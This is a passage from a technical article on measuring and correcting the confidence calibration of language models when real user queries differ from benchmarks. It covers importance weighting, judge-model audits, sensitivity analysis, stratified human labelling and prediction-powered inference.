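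Estimates of calibration error have the same limit. If the model's confidence is 3/4, its ECE is 50 points in the first target and 0 in the second, so any single estimate is wrong by at least 25 points in one of them. More logs would not help, because they would look the same in both targets. Covariate shift and label shift are assumptions that fill in the missing information, and neither can be confirmed from the logs alone.

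### Agreement between answers as a substitute for labels

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, rely on a different assumption. The model answers each unlabelled query twice, and the developer records whether the two answers match. Among answers with similar confidence scores, the share that match estimates how often the model repeats itself, and this share becomes the new confidence. The remaining error has an upper limit:

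|accuracy − confidence| ≤ |repetition rate − confidence| + |accuracy − repetition rate|

where accuracy and the repetition rate are both measured among answers with the same new confidence. With enough unlabelled queries the first term on the right becomes small. Only labels can show how large the second one is.

Over 36 pairings of an open reasoning model with a data set, the simplest version of the method had an average ECE of 0.069, compared with 0.197 for the models' token probabilities and 0.051 for a method trained on labels. The simplest version fails when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. It can also fail when the target questions differ from those it was fitted on. When Zollo and colleagues fitted it on one set of maths questions and tested it on another, its ECE was 0.140, higher than the 0.101 of the uncorrected token probabilities. A developer who has logs of the target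 queries can avoid that problem by fitting on them.

The rate at which the model repeats its answers gives the developer a second estimate of accuracy to compare with the weighted one. If the weighted benchmark implies 80% accuracy at a confidence of 0.8, but the model repeats only 60% of those answers, the assumption behind at least one of the estimates is wrong. Agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because both can be too high on a subject where the model confidently repeats its errors.

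### An audit of thirteen judges

Afrin and Shihab also tested corrections that were fitted on one kind of task and used on another. Thirteen language models acted as judges. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, then scored from 0 to 1 how likely the other model's answer was to be correct. Eight judges were open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, four had 7 to 9 billion, and one was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks came from eight domains, including school mathematics, yes-or-no questions, summaries and code.

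Each transfer fitted a correction for one judge on 24 items from one domain and tested it on 24 items from another. The main part of the audit, shown in the table, covers 448 transfers with the eight smaller judges. The stronger judges and a repeat with answers from a second model bring the total to 1,176.

| Correction | Fitted on | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
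| Temperature scaling | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, weighted | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, then EM for label shift | One other domain, plus 16 unlabelled target scores | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 target labels | −0.136 | 12% |

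Sixteen labels from the target gave the best result, a harm rate of 9%. The paper compares this with 34% for Platt scaling fitted on labels from elsewhere, but that comparison changes both the labels and the method. When the method is held fixed, using labels from the target lowers the rate from 34% to 12% for Platt scaling, but only from 13% to 9% for temperature scaling, where the confidence intervals overlap widely.

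The uncorrected scores were also very poor, with an average Brier score of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always saying 0.5. The best correction brought the average down to 0.243. Much of the gain probably came from pulling extreme scores towards the middle.

The stronger judges are therefore a better guide to current systems. The four with 7 to 9 billion parameters started with an average Brier score of 0.299. Platt scaling fitted on another domain made 55% of their transfers worse and raised the average score by 0.018, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 target labels lowered it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is only one judge, with 56 transfers, but its results went in the same direction. Its score started at 0.232, rose by 0.052 with the scaling from another domain, and fell by 0.052 with the scaling from target labels. A correction fitted on another domain can do more harm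 when the original confidences are already decent.

### Tests with a known answer

A failed correction can mean that the assumption is false or that the code is wrong. To tell these apart, Afrin and Shihab built artificial targets from real judge scores, so they knew which shift was present. The table gives the average Brier score for each target.

| Shift | Platt scaling | With estimated correction | With true correction |
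|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, strong | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Covariate shift, mild | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of domain | 0.362 | 0.362 | Unknown |

In the strong covariate shift, accuracy was 75% for scores below the median and 25% for scores above it. Platt scaling couldn't fit this drop, because the audit required that confidence never fall as scores rise. It could fit well in only one region. High scores were common in the source and low scores were common in the target, so weighting moved the good fit to the low scores. In the mild covariate shift, Platt scaling fitted well enough everywhere and the weights made no difference. Under conditional shift, the scores stayed the same but the accuracy at each score changed from c to 1 − c, so no weights could help.

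The strong shift shows that the weighting code works, but it is a shift in the scores themselves, so it doesn't test whether features of the question text can capture a change of domain. On the real transfers, the classifier that estimated the weights from question text typically separated the two domains perfectly (median AUROC 1.0), and the weighted correction did no better than the unweighted one.

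The label-shift correction helped when the data were constructed to have label shift, but it did harm on real transfers. With the second set of answers, it made the estimate worse on 59% of those transfers. Changing from mathematics to summaries evidently changes more than the share of correct answers. The correction also had only 16 unlabelled scores from which to estimate that share, so noise may have caused some of the harm.

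### Accuracy gaps and certificates

A drop in accuracy between benchmark and target looks like an obvious warning sign, though a developer needs target labels to measure it. The mathematical connection to calibration is loose. Calibration error is always at least the distance between overall accuracy and mean confidence, so if the two were equal on the benchmark,

calibration error in the target ≥ |change in accuracy| − |change in mean confidence|

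If accuracy falls by 20 points and mean confidence by 15, calibration error is at least 5 points. If both fall by 20, the bound is zero and the model may or may not be calibrated. In the audit, the accuracy gap had a correlation of 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) with how much Platt scaling changed the Brier score, and the correlation was 0.09 when the second set of answers was used. Computing the gap from the same labels as the change in Brier score would have inflated the first correlation to 0.44. The uncorrected Brier score on 16 labelled target items was a better predictor of the change, and it remained predictive with both sets of answers.

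Afrin and Shihab turned the bound into a certificate that rejects a correction when its calibration error must exceed a tolerance. The certificate first subtracts a margin for sampling error in every average it uses. With 16 labels from each domain, six candidate corrections and 95% confidence, the margins add up to about 2.7, while the accuracy gap can't exceed 1, so the certificate rejected nothing. With 1,024 labels from each domain, the margins total 0.33, and in simulations the certificate rejected only 13% of the corrections whose calibration error exceeded a tolerance of 0.10. It never rejected a correction wrongly, but a developer with that many labels could put them to much better use.

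The audit has other limits. The answers came from models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and each domain had 40 items. All 448 main transfers reuse the same eight judges and eight domains, so they provide far less evidence than 448 independent transfers would. In two domains, automatic rules were used instead of human checks of correctness. On the summaries, a small language model assigned 65% of the labels. The audit measures how well a correction transfers, which is related to estimating a model's existing calibration but isn't the same task.

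### Why 23.9 out of 24 was no sign of overlap

On the real transfers, the classifier had found no overlap, even though the weighted samples of 24 items had a median effective sample size of 23.9, which would suggest excellent overlap.

The effective sample size uses only the weights, and it equals the number of items whenever the weights are equal. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, point out that it ignores where the samples lie. It would stay at its maximum even if every item were a copy of one question that hardly matters to the target distribution.

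Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions from domain A and none from domain B, while the target is split evenly between the two. Questions from A are half as common in the target as in the benchmark, so each gets a weight of 0.5. Normalizing turns every weight into 1, and the effective sample size is the full 1,000. If accuracy at a confidence of 0.8 is 90% in A and 60% in B, and half of the target's answers at that confidence come from each domain, the weighted estimate is 90% but the true accuracy is 75%.

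The mean weight before normalizing reveals the gap because it equals the share of the target that the benchmark covers. That share is 1 when overlap is complete and 0.5 here. The developer has to compute the mean with the correct ratio of sample sizes and with a classifier that was not trained on the questions it scores.

In the audit, the classifier was a regularized regression on the words of 24 source and 16 target texts. The weights were nearly equal partly because regularization keeps such a classifier's probabilities moderate and clipping at the 95th percentile capped the largest weights. The developer should therefore inspect the weights before clipping. The audit did not use cross-fitting, so the AUROC of 1.0 was apparently measured on the texts used to train the classifier. With so many words and so few texts, the classifier might have separated even two random halves of the same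 data set. The domains do differ a great deal, but this AUROC is weaker evidence of that than it looks.

Another limitation of the effective sample size is that it doesn't depend on the quantity being estimated. Elvira and colleagues note that the same weighted sample can give a precise estimate of one average and a very inaccurate estimate of another. For calibration, it is better to compute the effective sample size separately for each confidence bin. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) mentions Pareto smoothing, which stabilizes extreme weights and diagnoses whether the estimate is reliable. It is useful when a few questions carry most of the weight, but the example with domains A and B has no extreme weights.

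### Checking the weights and the whole procedure

The classifier's AUROC on texts it has not seen is a sensible first check. A value near 0.5 means that the classifier can't separate benchmark questions from target queries, and a value near 1 means that the two sets overlap little or not at all in the features it uses. Values in between are ambiguous. In the earlier example, where everyday questions make up 20% of the benchmark and 70% of the target, the best possible AUROC is 0.75. It is also 0.75 when the benchmark lacks domain B, but weighting works perfectly in the first case and misses half the target in the second. The mean weight distinguishes the two cases because it is 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

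Next, the developer should check balance, meaning whether the weighted benchmark matches the logs on each recorded feature, such as topic shares, average length and predicted difficulty. In a transfer from mathematics to summaries with nearly equal weights, the weighted benchmark would still consist entirely of mathematics, so this check would have revealed a failure that could not be seen from the effective sample size.

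A harder test is to compare the weighted benchmark with the logs on a feature that the classifier did not use. Confidence is a good candidate, as it was for comparing questions within a stratum. If its distribution differs between the two, the weights do not fully correct the mix of questions, or the test setup differs from the product. A match is some evidence that the mix is right, but it is not evidence about accuracy, as the two-target proof shows.

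The developer can then test the complete procedure on a case where the true answer is known. To do this, the developer draws an artificial target set from the benchmark with a different mix of questions, hides its labels, runs every step from the classifier to the final ECE, and compares the result with the ECE computed from the hidden labels. The shift has to be large enough to change the uncorrected estimate noticeably. Otherwise the test resembles the audit's mild shift, where leaving the estimate uncorrected worked just as well.

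An artificial target comes from the benchmark itself, so it can't contain conditional shift. To test for the effects of that shift, the developer should also hold out a second labelled benchmark and treat it as a mock target. If the corrected ECE is off by 8 points on mock targets and the uncorrected ECE is off by 7, there is little reason to trust the correction on real traffic. Several mock targets give a rough idea of the typical error, though results that share a benchmark are not independent. The test may still be unrealistic, because real queries may differ from any benchmark more than benchmarks differ from one another.

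### How far benchmark prompts are from real queries

In *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) measured how much benchmark questions about climate differ from the ones users ask. They compared 6,070 queries from three sources of real conversations with about 3,000 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. A language model labelled each question's topic, the user's intent and the expected form of the answer.

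The three sets of real queries had very similar topic mixes, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical proportions. This is encouraging for researchers who estimate a topic mix from public conversations. The benchmark's mix was quite different, with a share of atmospheric science about 63 percentage points larger than in the real queries and almost nothing on climate policy or the energy transition. Fact lookup made up as much as 60% of the benchmark, roughly 40 points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing.

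Reweighting by topic would not have been enough, because the differences in intent and answer form remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at atmospheric science. On policy questions, there was also too little overlap for weights to work. Some of the mismatch is irrelevant to calibration, because many requests for writing or advice have no right or wrong answer. The comparison also covers only one benchmark, and a language model made the labels.

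*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from a company's research lab, compared the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 ordinary queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19, depending on the method, while their similarity to the user queries was about 0.06. The three-to-one ratio probably exaggerates the separation, because queries this varied may be just as dissimilar to one another. By another measure, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries. These adversarial prompts were never meant to resemble ordinary use, but the result shows that a developer has to measure how close a second benchmark from the same field is before treating it as a close or distant mock target.

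User queries also change over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) measured the shift in 192 pairs of data sets that differed in time, user group or place, with 72 random pairs as a baseline. The shift grew with the time between the two sets, and models trained on the earlier prompts did worse on the later ones. A random baseline would also be useful in the checks above, because if two random halves of the logs differ as much as the benchmark differs from the logs, the measured distance is mostly noise.

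### When even the ranking fails

On harder questions, a model's confidence can have no relation to whether its answers are correct. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on 500 questions from each of three medical benchmarks, measuring confidence as the difference between the probabilities of the model's two most likely options.

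| Benchmark | Level | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, medical | Broad biomedical | 80.8% | 0.891 |
| MedQA | US licensing exam | 72.2% | 0.781 |
| MedXpertQA | Specialist | 14.8% | 0.506 |

On the specialist questions, confidence was no better than chance at separating correct from wrong answers. Suppose a developer used MedQA to estimate calibration on specialist queries, where accuracy would be around 15% at any confidence level. High-confidence MedQA answers are right much more often than low-confidence ones, and reweighting can change the proportions of each but can't remove that difference in accuracy.

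Other ways to measure confidence did no better. In a sample of 200 specialist questions, agreement between repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.52, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer. The method of Zollo et al. fails in this situation. She et al. also multiplied the confidence for each target question by a weight based on the question's resemblance to MedQA. AUROC was 0.503 on the specialist questions, and on MMLU-Pro it fell from 0.891 to 0.160. They were trying to improve the ranking rather than estimate calibration, but the result shows that recognizing an unfamiliar question is not enough to identify which answers are wrong.

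Five larger models, which stated their confidence in words, had AUROCs between 0.408 and 0.614 on the specialist questions. Three of them had scored above 0.8 on MedQA. The other two were already near chance on MedQA, but those figures are very uncertain because the models made so few mistakes on their 200 questions (DeepSeek-V4-Pro made only eight). The format may also explain part of the decline, since MedQA has four options per question and MedXpertQA has ten.

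In the judge audit, AUROC changed by 0.117 on average between domains, and by more than 0.25 in a tenth of transfers. A mock target of harder questions is therefore worth including even if users seem to ask easy ones. If AUROC falls sharply on that target, the developer knows that the estimate depends on how many hard questions the traffic contains.

### Sensitivity analysis for conditional shift

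None of these checks can rule out conditional shift in the real target. A developer can still calculate how much of it a claim would survive. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, assume that the odds of the outcome in the target are r times the odds for the same features in the source. If c(x) is the accuracy on benchmark questions with features x, accuracy on matching target queries is

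r × c(x) / [r × c(x) + 1 − c(x)]

With r = 1 there is no conditional shift. An accuracy of 80% has odds of 4, so halving the odds gives 2 / 3 = 67% and doubling them gives 8 / 9 = 89%. (The paper writes r as an exponential, e to the power η, and calls the method an exponential tilt.)

The formula has the same form as the odds correction for label shift, but here the factor is an assumption, to be tried at several values after correcting the mix of questions. In the example of everyday and obscure questions, the weighted ECE was 1.4 points. The next table applies the same factor to all four combinations of question type and confidence.

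| Odds factor r | Overall accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68.4% | +8.8 points | 8.8 points | 0.168 |
| 1 | 77.8% | −0.6 points | 1.4 points | 0.133 |
| 2 | 85.6% | −8.4 points | 8.4 points | 0.112 |

A fairly modest change in either direction multiplies the estimated ECE by six. When the odds double, calibration gets worse, but the Brier score improves because there are fewer wrong answers.

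Finding the values of r at which a claim fails is often more useful. Here, the claim that ECE is below 5 points holds if r is between about 0.66 and 1.44. For questions with a benchmark accuracy of 80%, that corresponds to a target accuracy between 73% and 85%. A developer who thinks users' questions could easily be harder than this range allows, within the same categories, should not make the claim.

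Outside knowledge about overall accuracy can help to choose the range for the odds factor. If the developer is confident that accuracy in use is between 70% and 85%, the factor must be between about 0.56 and 1.88. Steingrimsson and colleagues used a similar approach for a model that predicts death within ten years of heart surgery. The source was 430 patients who had surgery outside a randomized trial, half of whom were used to fit the model, and the target was 337 surgery patients inside the trial. They assumed that the death rate inside the trial was between half and twice the 18.6% rate outside it. The odds factor then ranged from 0.39 to 3.5, and the estimated Brier score from 0.11 to 0.27.

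With enough data, their main estimator gives the right answer for a chosen factor even if the model that separates source from target is wrong. But it needs a correct model of accuracy on the source, so it is not fully doubly robust, unlike the estimator that Morrison and colleagues use under covariate shift.

Using a single factor also means assuming that the odds of a correct answer change by the same proportion for every question. In the earlier case of harder everyday questions, accuracy fell only for answers at a confidence of 0.9, so the developer should also vary the factor by topic and confidence level. Halving and doubling the odds can be far too narrow a range when the data doesn't include difficulty. The odds for the two targets in the proof differ by a factor of 9, and Qwen2.5-32B's odds of a correct answer were 15 times higher on MedQA than on MedXpertQA.

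## Labelling a sample of target traffic

To detect conditional shift, the developer has to grade some of the model's answers to real queries. The grades are valid no matter how much the benchmark differs from the traffic, but grading takes people's time, so it matters which answers the developer chooses to grade.

### Drawing the sample

The developer takes the logged queries in the target population, reruns the current model on them in the product's setup, and draws answers at random. Every answer must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Answers that a colleague happened to review do not meet this condition, and no weights can make them represent the traffic.

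If 80 of 100 graded answers in a confidence bin are right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Halving the standard error takes 400 labels in the bin instead of 100. A ten-bin curve with 100 labels per bin takes 1,000 labels and can still miss a five-point gap in any one bin.

Rare kinds of question need oversampling. If 500 of 10,000 logged queries are about law, a random sample of 200 would contain about ten legal questions. Suppose the developer instead grades 100 legal questions and 100 others. Each legal question then has a 1 in 5 chance of selection, and each other question has a 1 in 95 chance. To correct for the oversampling, the developer weights each graded answer by the inverse of its chance of selection, then computes the weighted accuracy in each confidence bin as before.

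The unweighted accuracy is 75%, which would make the model look overconfident by 15 points. With weights of 5 and 95, accuracy is (60 × 5 + 90 × 95) / 10,000 = 88.5%, and the model is overconfident by only 1.5 points. Oversampling legal questions lowers the standard error of their accuracy from about 15 points to 4.9, but raises the standard error of overall accuracy from 2.3 points to 2.9.

### Dividing the labels

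The developer can also decide in advance how many answers to grade in each cell, meaning each combination of category and confidence. Let t(k) be the share of logged answers in cell k, c(k) their accuracy and n(k) the number of labels. The variance of the estimated overall accuracy is the sum of t(k)² × c(k) × (1 − c(k)) / n(k). For a fixed total number of labels, it is smallest when n(k) is proportional to t(k) × √(c(k) × (1 − c(k))), a rule known as Neyman allocation.

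The table shows how 400 labels are divided among the four cells of the earlier example, in this order: everyday at 0.9, everyday at 0.5, obscure at 0.9 and obscure at 0.5.

| Allocation | Labels per cell | Standard error, overall accuracy | Standard error, obscure at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 224, 56, 48, 72 | 2.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Proportional to traffic | 224, 56, 48, 72 | 1.8 points | 6.3 points |
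| Neyman | 147, 83, 63, 107 | 1.7 points | 5.5 points |
| Equal | 100 each | 1.7 points | 4.3 points |

Equal allocation does well here because the cells don't differ much in size. It does badly when nearly all answers have high confidence. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found this in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* for GPT-5.5 on 8,000 multiple-choice questions. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and simulated grading 200 of them. The typical error in overall accuracy was 4.56 points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation based on the true variances. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points.

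Estimating a calibration curve takes more labels in sparse bins than estimating an overall average does. If the groups are the confidence bins, noise in ECE is lowest when n(k), the number of labels in bin k, is proportional to the Neyman product (the bin's share of traffic times the standard deviation of its labels) raised to the power 2/3. This allocation lies between Neyman and equal allocation.

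Neyman allocation requires accuracies that the developer doesn't know yet, and guessing them from confidence is risky. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, used an automatic grader's scores to guess the variances for 19 question-answering systems. Compared with proportional allocation, the mean squared error ranged from 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher. In the worst case, the scores in the top group were almost 1, so the rule cut that group from 25 labels to five, although people accepted only 77% of its answers. With an overconfident language model, the rule would fail in the same way, taking labels away from the bins where overconfidence is most harmful. Proportional allocation with a minimum number of labels per bin is a safer default.

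A pilot round of grading can supply better guesses, but chance results in the pilot then affect how many more labels each group gets. If every pilot answer in a group happens to be right, the group seems to have no variance and gets few further labels, so they do little to correct the lucky result. A group with an unlucky pilot result gets more labels, which dilute the error. When Liu and colleagues pooled pilot and later labels in the usual way, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

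### Several queries from one user

Answers to the same person tend to be right or wrong together, because people return to the same subjects. If the sample has m queries from each user and the outcomes of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

times what it would be for independent answers. Each answer contributes its own variance plus a fraction ρ of it for each of the m − 1 others. With five queries per user and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so 900 labels are worth 900 / 1.8 = 500. A developer who treats them as 900 independent labels will report intervals about 25% too narrow.

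Only the number of graded queries per user matters here. A random sample of 400 queries from a product with a million users will rarely include many from the same person. If the product has few users, the developer can grade one randomly chosen query from each. A query from someone who sent 40 then has a 1 in 40 chance of selection, so it needs 40 times the weight of a query from someone who sent one. If the sample includes several queries per user, the developer can get valid confidence intervals from a bootstrap that resamples whole users.

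### Deciding what counts as correct

Graders need enough subject knowledge to check the answers, as well as written rules for grading partly correct answers and abstentions. They should not see the model's confidence, which could influence their judgement.

Grading errors distort the curve most at its ends. If graders mislabel 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, a true accuracy of 95% appears as 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%, while a true accuracy of 50% stays at 50%. A calibrated model would therefore look overconfident by 4.5 points on answers it gives with 95% confidence. A good use of extra time is to have two people grade each of the model's most confident answers and a third settle disagreements.

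Some answers will remain disputed or impossible to check. Suppose 100 answers in a bin include 76 that are right, 16 that are wrong and 8 that are unresolved. Accuracy is then between 76% and 84%. Dropping the unresolved answers gives 83%, which assumes they are right as often as the others. Unresolved answers probably come more often from hard questions, so the developer should report the range as well.

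Outcomes recorded by the product can't replace grading, because they don't always show whether an answer was correct. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* gives an example from a system that looks for leaked passwords and keys in code. A developer may close an alert because it was false, but also because they replaced the key, accepted the risk or needed to unblock other work. GitHub suggests letting a language model handle clear cases and having people review the doubtful ones, along with an occasional sample of the clear ones. To use those samples in a calibration estimate, we need to know each answer's chance of being selected. If people grade all 200 doubtful answers and a random 100 of the 1,800 clear ones, each graded clear answer counts 18 times.

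### Errors of automated graders

A language model can grade every logged answer, but its mistakes change the shape of the calibration curve. For example, a grader might accept 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Where the model being graded is right on 80% of answers, the grader accepts 0.95 × 80% + 0.30 × 20% = 82%, which is close. Where the model is right on only 40%, the grader accepts 56%, which makes the model look less overconfident than it is on the questions where it does worst.

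If the grader accepts a share q of the answers, the true accuracy is (q − f) / (s − f), by the same inversion used to estimate a new base rate from confidence scores. Estimating s and f requires human labels, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) builds intervals that include the uncertainty from both those labels and the graded test answers. The estimates of s and f may not hold for answers other than the ones people labelled. For example, a new model may write more persuasive wrong answers, which would raise f.

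The inversion often saves no human work. Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another's answers on the multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs of grader and graded model. Even with unlimited free automated grades, the inversion required fewer human labels than hand-grading a random sample in only six pairs. On a second benchmark, whose questions include images, it did not reduce the number of human labels for any pair.

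A grader's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would save human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as grading by hand. GPT-5.5 is right on 80.5% of these questions, so a grader that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate.

### Combining a grader with human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the grader differently. Let Y be 1 if a person finds an answer correct and 0 otherwise, and let G be the grader's verdict on the same scale. For any grader,

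average of Y = average of G + average of (Y − G)

The developer estimates the first term on the right from all N logged answers, and the second from the n answers that people have graded:

estimate = (mean of G over all logs) + (mean of Y − G over the labelled sample)

If the labelled sample is random, the second term removes the grader's bias on average, whatever kind of mistakes it makes. The variance is approximately

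var(G) / N + var(Y − G) / n

With many logs the first part is small, so the method beats human labels alone when Y − G varies less than Y does.

For calibration, the developer applies the estimator separately in each confidence bin and subtracts the result from the bin's mean confidence. A single correction for all bins would not be enough, because the grader in the example above was off by 2 points at one level of accuracy and by 16 at another.

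Suppose a bin has 2,000 logged answers and the grader accepts 82% of them. People label 100 of the answers and find 79 correct. The grader accepts 84 of the same 100, wrongly accepting eight and wrongly rejecting three. Adjusting the grader's 82% by the difference on the labelled sample gives an estimate of 82 + (79 − 84) = 77%. Its standard error is about 3.4 points, compared with 4.1 for the 100 human labels alone. Matching 3.4 points without the grader would take about 144 human labels.

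PPI++, a refinement, puts a weight λ on the grader, much as β weighted the cheap signal in Zhang, Lyu and colleagues' estimate. It takes the mean of Y in the labelled sample and subtracts λ times the amount by which the grader's mean in that sample exceeds its mean over all logs. With λ = 1 this is the estimator above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader. The best weight is close to the covariance of Y and G divided by the variance of G. In the example it is about 0.68, which gives an estimate of 77.6% that is about as precise as one from 166 human labels without the grader, though it uses only 100. In large samples, an estimate with the best weight is at least as precise as one from human labels alone, but estimating that weight from a few labels adds noise.

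*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no grades, even the version with λ = 1 has a lower large-sample variance than the inversion unless the grader is perfect. The figure of six pairs out of 56 therefore reflects the limits of the inversion, and a weighted grader might help in more of the 56.

### How much graders save in practice

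The largest reported gains come from applying the estimator within strata, each with its own λ. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) divided answers into ten groups by the grader's score. On a set of multilingual summaries, 300 human ratings gave an interval about as narrow as 600 would have given without a grader. On questions that required a supporting document, the estimator narrowed the interval by about 20% without strata and by as much as 30% with them.

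More recent tests suggest that most of the benefit comes from stratifying by grader score. Liu and colleagues divided the items into ten groups by score, sampled from each group in proportion to its size, and took the weighted average of the human labels. Adding the best possible linear correction from the grader then lowered the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. Without score groups, corrections lowered it by 4% to 38% on human preference data. Grouping and correction both use the information in the grader's scores, so correction adds little after grouping.

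A developer can get most of the gain by splitting each confidence bin into two or three groups by grader score and averaging the human labels with the right weights. Using more groups can increase the error. In one test with 100 labels, a finer split created 40 strata, 30 of which had only two labels each. Halving the number of score groups lowered the error.

Adding a grader to human labels sometimes does not make an estimate more precise. Chen and colleagues compared pairs of chatbots using between 41 and 49 human preferences per pair, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. The 90% intervals from PPI++ had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30, much narrower than the 0.76 to 0.96 from the inversion. However, the usual formula for a plain average of the same human labels gives widths of about 0.23 to 0.26. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares graders with workers' ratings and takes its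 labels in clusters by task. In that study, adding the grader left the typical standard deviation unchanged and widened the intervals at every budget.

### Testing the reweighted estimate

A labelled sample can also show whether the benchmark estimate was right. Before labelling the sample, the developer records the predicted accuracy in each bin, with its standard error, and fixes the weights, the bins and the grading rules. Otherwise the developer could too easily adjust the clipping limit or merge two categories until the prediction fits.

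In the running example, the accuracy estimated from the weighted benchmark was 91.5% at a confidence of 0.9 and 48.8% at 0.5. Suppose the developer grades 400 answers sampled in proportion to traffic, and users' everyday questions are harder than the benchmark's, as in the earlier case.

| Confidence | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the sample | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
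| 0.9 | 91.5% | 226 of 272 (83.1%) | −8.4 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.5 | 48.8% | 62 of 128 (48.4%) | −0.3 points | 5.7 points |

The standard error of the difference includes noise from both the benchmark and the new labels. In the 0.9 bin, the difference is three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The shortfall in this bin comes from everyday questions, where the model is right on only 190 of 224, or 85% instead of the predicted 95%. It is right on 36 of 48 obscure questions, exactly as predicted. ECE in the sample is 5.2 points, compared with a predicted 1.4.

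With ten bins, a correct prediction has about a 40% chance of being off by more than two standard errors in at least one. Raising the threshold to 2.8 standard errors lowers that chance to about 5%.

At 0.9, the developer should discard the benchmark figure for everyday questions and use the new labels. At 0.5, the two sources agree, and averaging them with weights inversely proportional to their variances would lower the standard error from 4.4 points to 2.8. But agreement within 5.7 points is weak evidence. If the benchmark figure has a bias of B, and V(1) and V(2) are the variances of the two estimates, averaging them lowers the expected squared error only when

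B² < V(1) + V(2)

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the difference. A bias of 8 points at 0.5 would therefore make the average worse than the new labels alone, and a test with a threshold of two standard errors would usually fail to detect it.

A safer way to keep using the benchmark is to fit a model of accuracy on it, predict the chance that each logged answer is correct, and use these predictions as G in the prediction-powered estimator. Good predictions reduce the noise, and if conditional shift has made them wrong, the human labels correct them.

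### Repairing confidence with few labels

Once the labels show that the model's confidence is wrong, the developer may want to correct it. Temperature scaling of a single confidence value seems suited to small samples because it fits only one number, the temperature T, which divides the log-odds. In the running example, T = 1.38 lowers a confidence of 0.9 to 0.83, the accuracy found in the sample, and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

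With only 20 labelled answers, about 14 would have a confidence of 0.9, and the accuracy measured on those 14 would have a standard error of 10 points. A measured accuracy one standard error too low would give T = 2.2, and one standard error too high would give T = 0.85, which would raise confidence when it should be lowered.

*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) found that fitting temperatures to 20 labels made calibration worse. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the average ECE for PaLM2-Large rose from 0.063 to 0.079. Sixteen target labels helped Afrin and Shihab's judges, but those judges started with far worse scores, and a rough correction can reduce a large error even when it is too noisy to reduce a small one. Li and colleagues also chose the temperature with the lowest ECE on the 20 examples, and ECE is very noisy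 in a sample that small.

The same number of labels reduces calibration error more when the developer knows which questions need separate corrections. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, studied Laya, a model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. It was overconfident by 22 points on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the pooled ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. Using a separate temperature for each type of question lowered the average ECE across types from 0.143 to 0.089 with ten labels per type, and to 0.073 with all the available labels.

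Part of that improvement depended on fitting and testing on similar questions. When Khan and Misri left out each of their seven question sets in turn, the average ECE was 0.099, and the correction worsened calibration on two of them. The questions were synthetic, and a language model supplied the labels.

A sample used to fit a correction can't also show that the correction works, so the developer has to set some labels aside for testing, or rotate which part of the sample is used for fitting and which for testing.

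### Recalibrating from unlabelled examples

Li and colleagues also built a recalibrator that needs no labels from the target. A small language model, LLaMA-7B, takes 20 unlabelled questions and predicts how accurate the larger model will be on questions of that kind.

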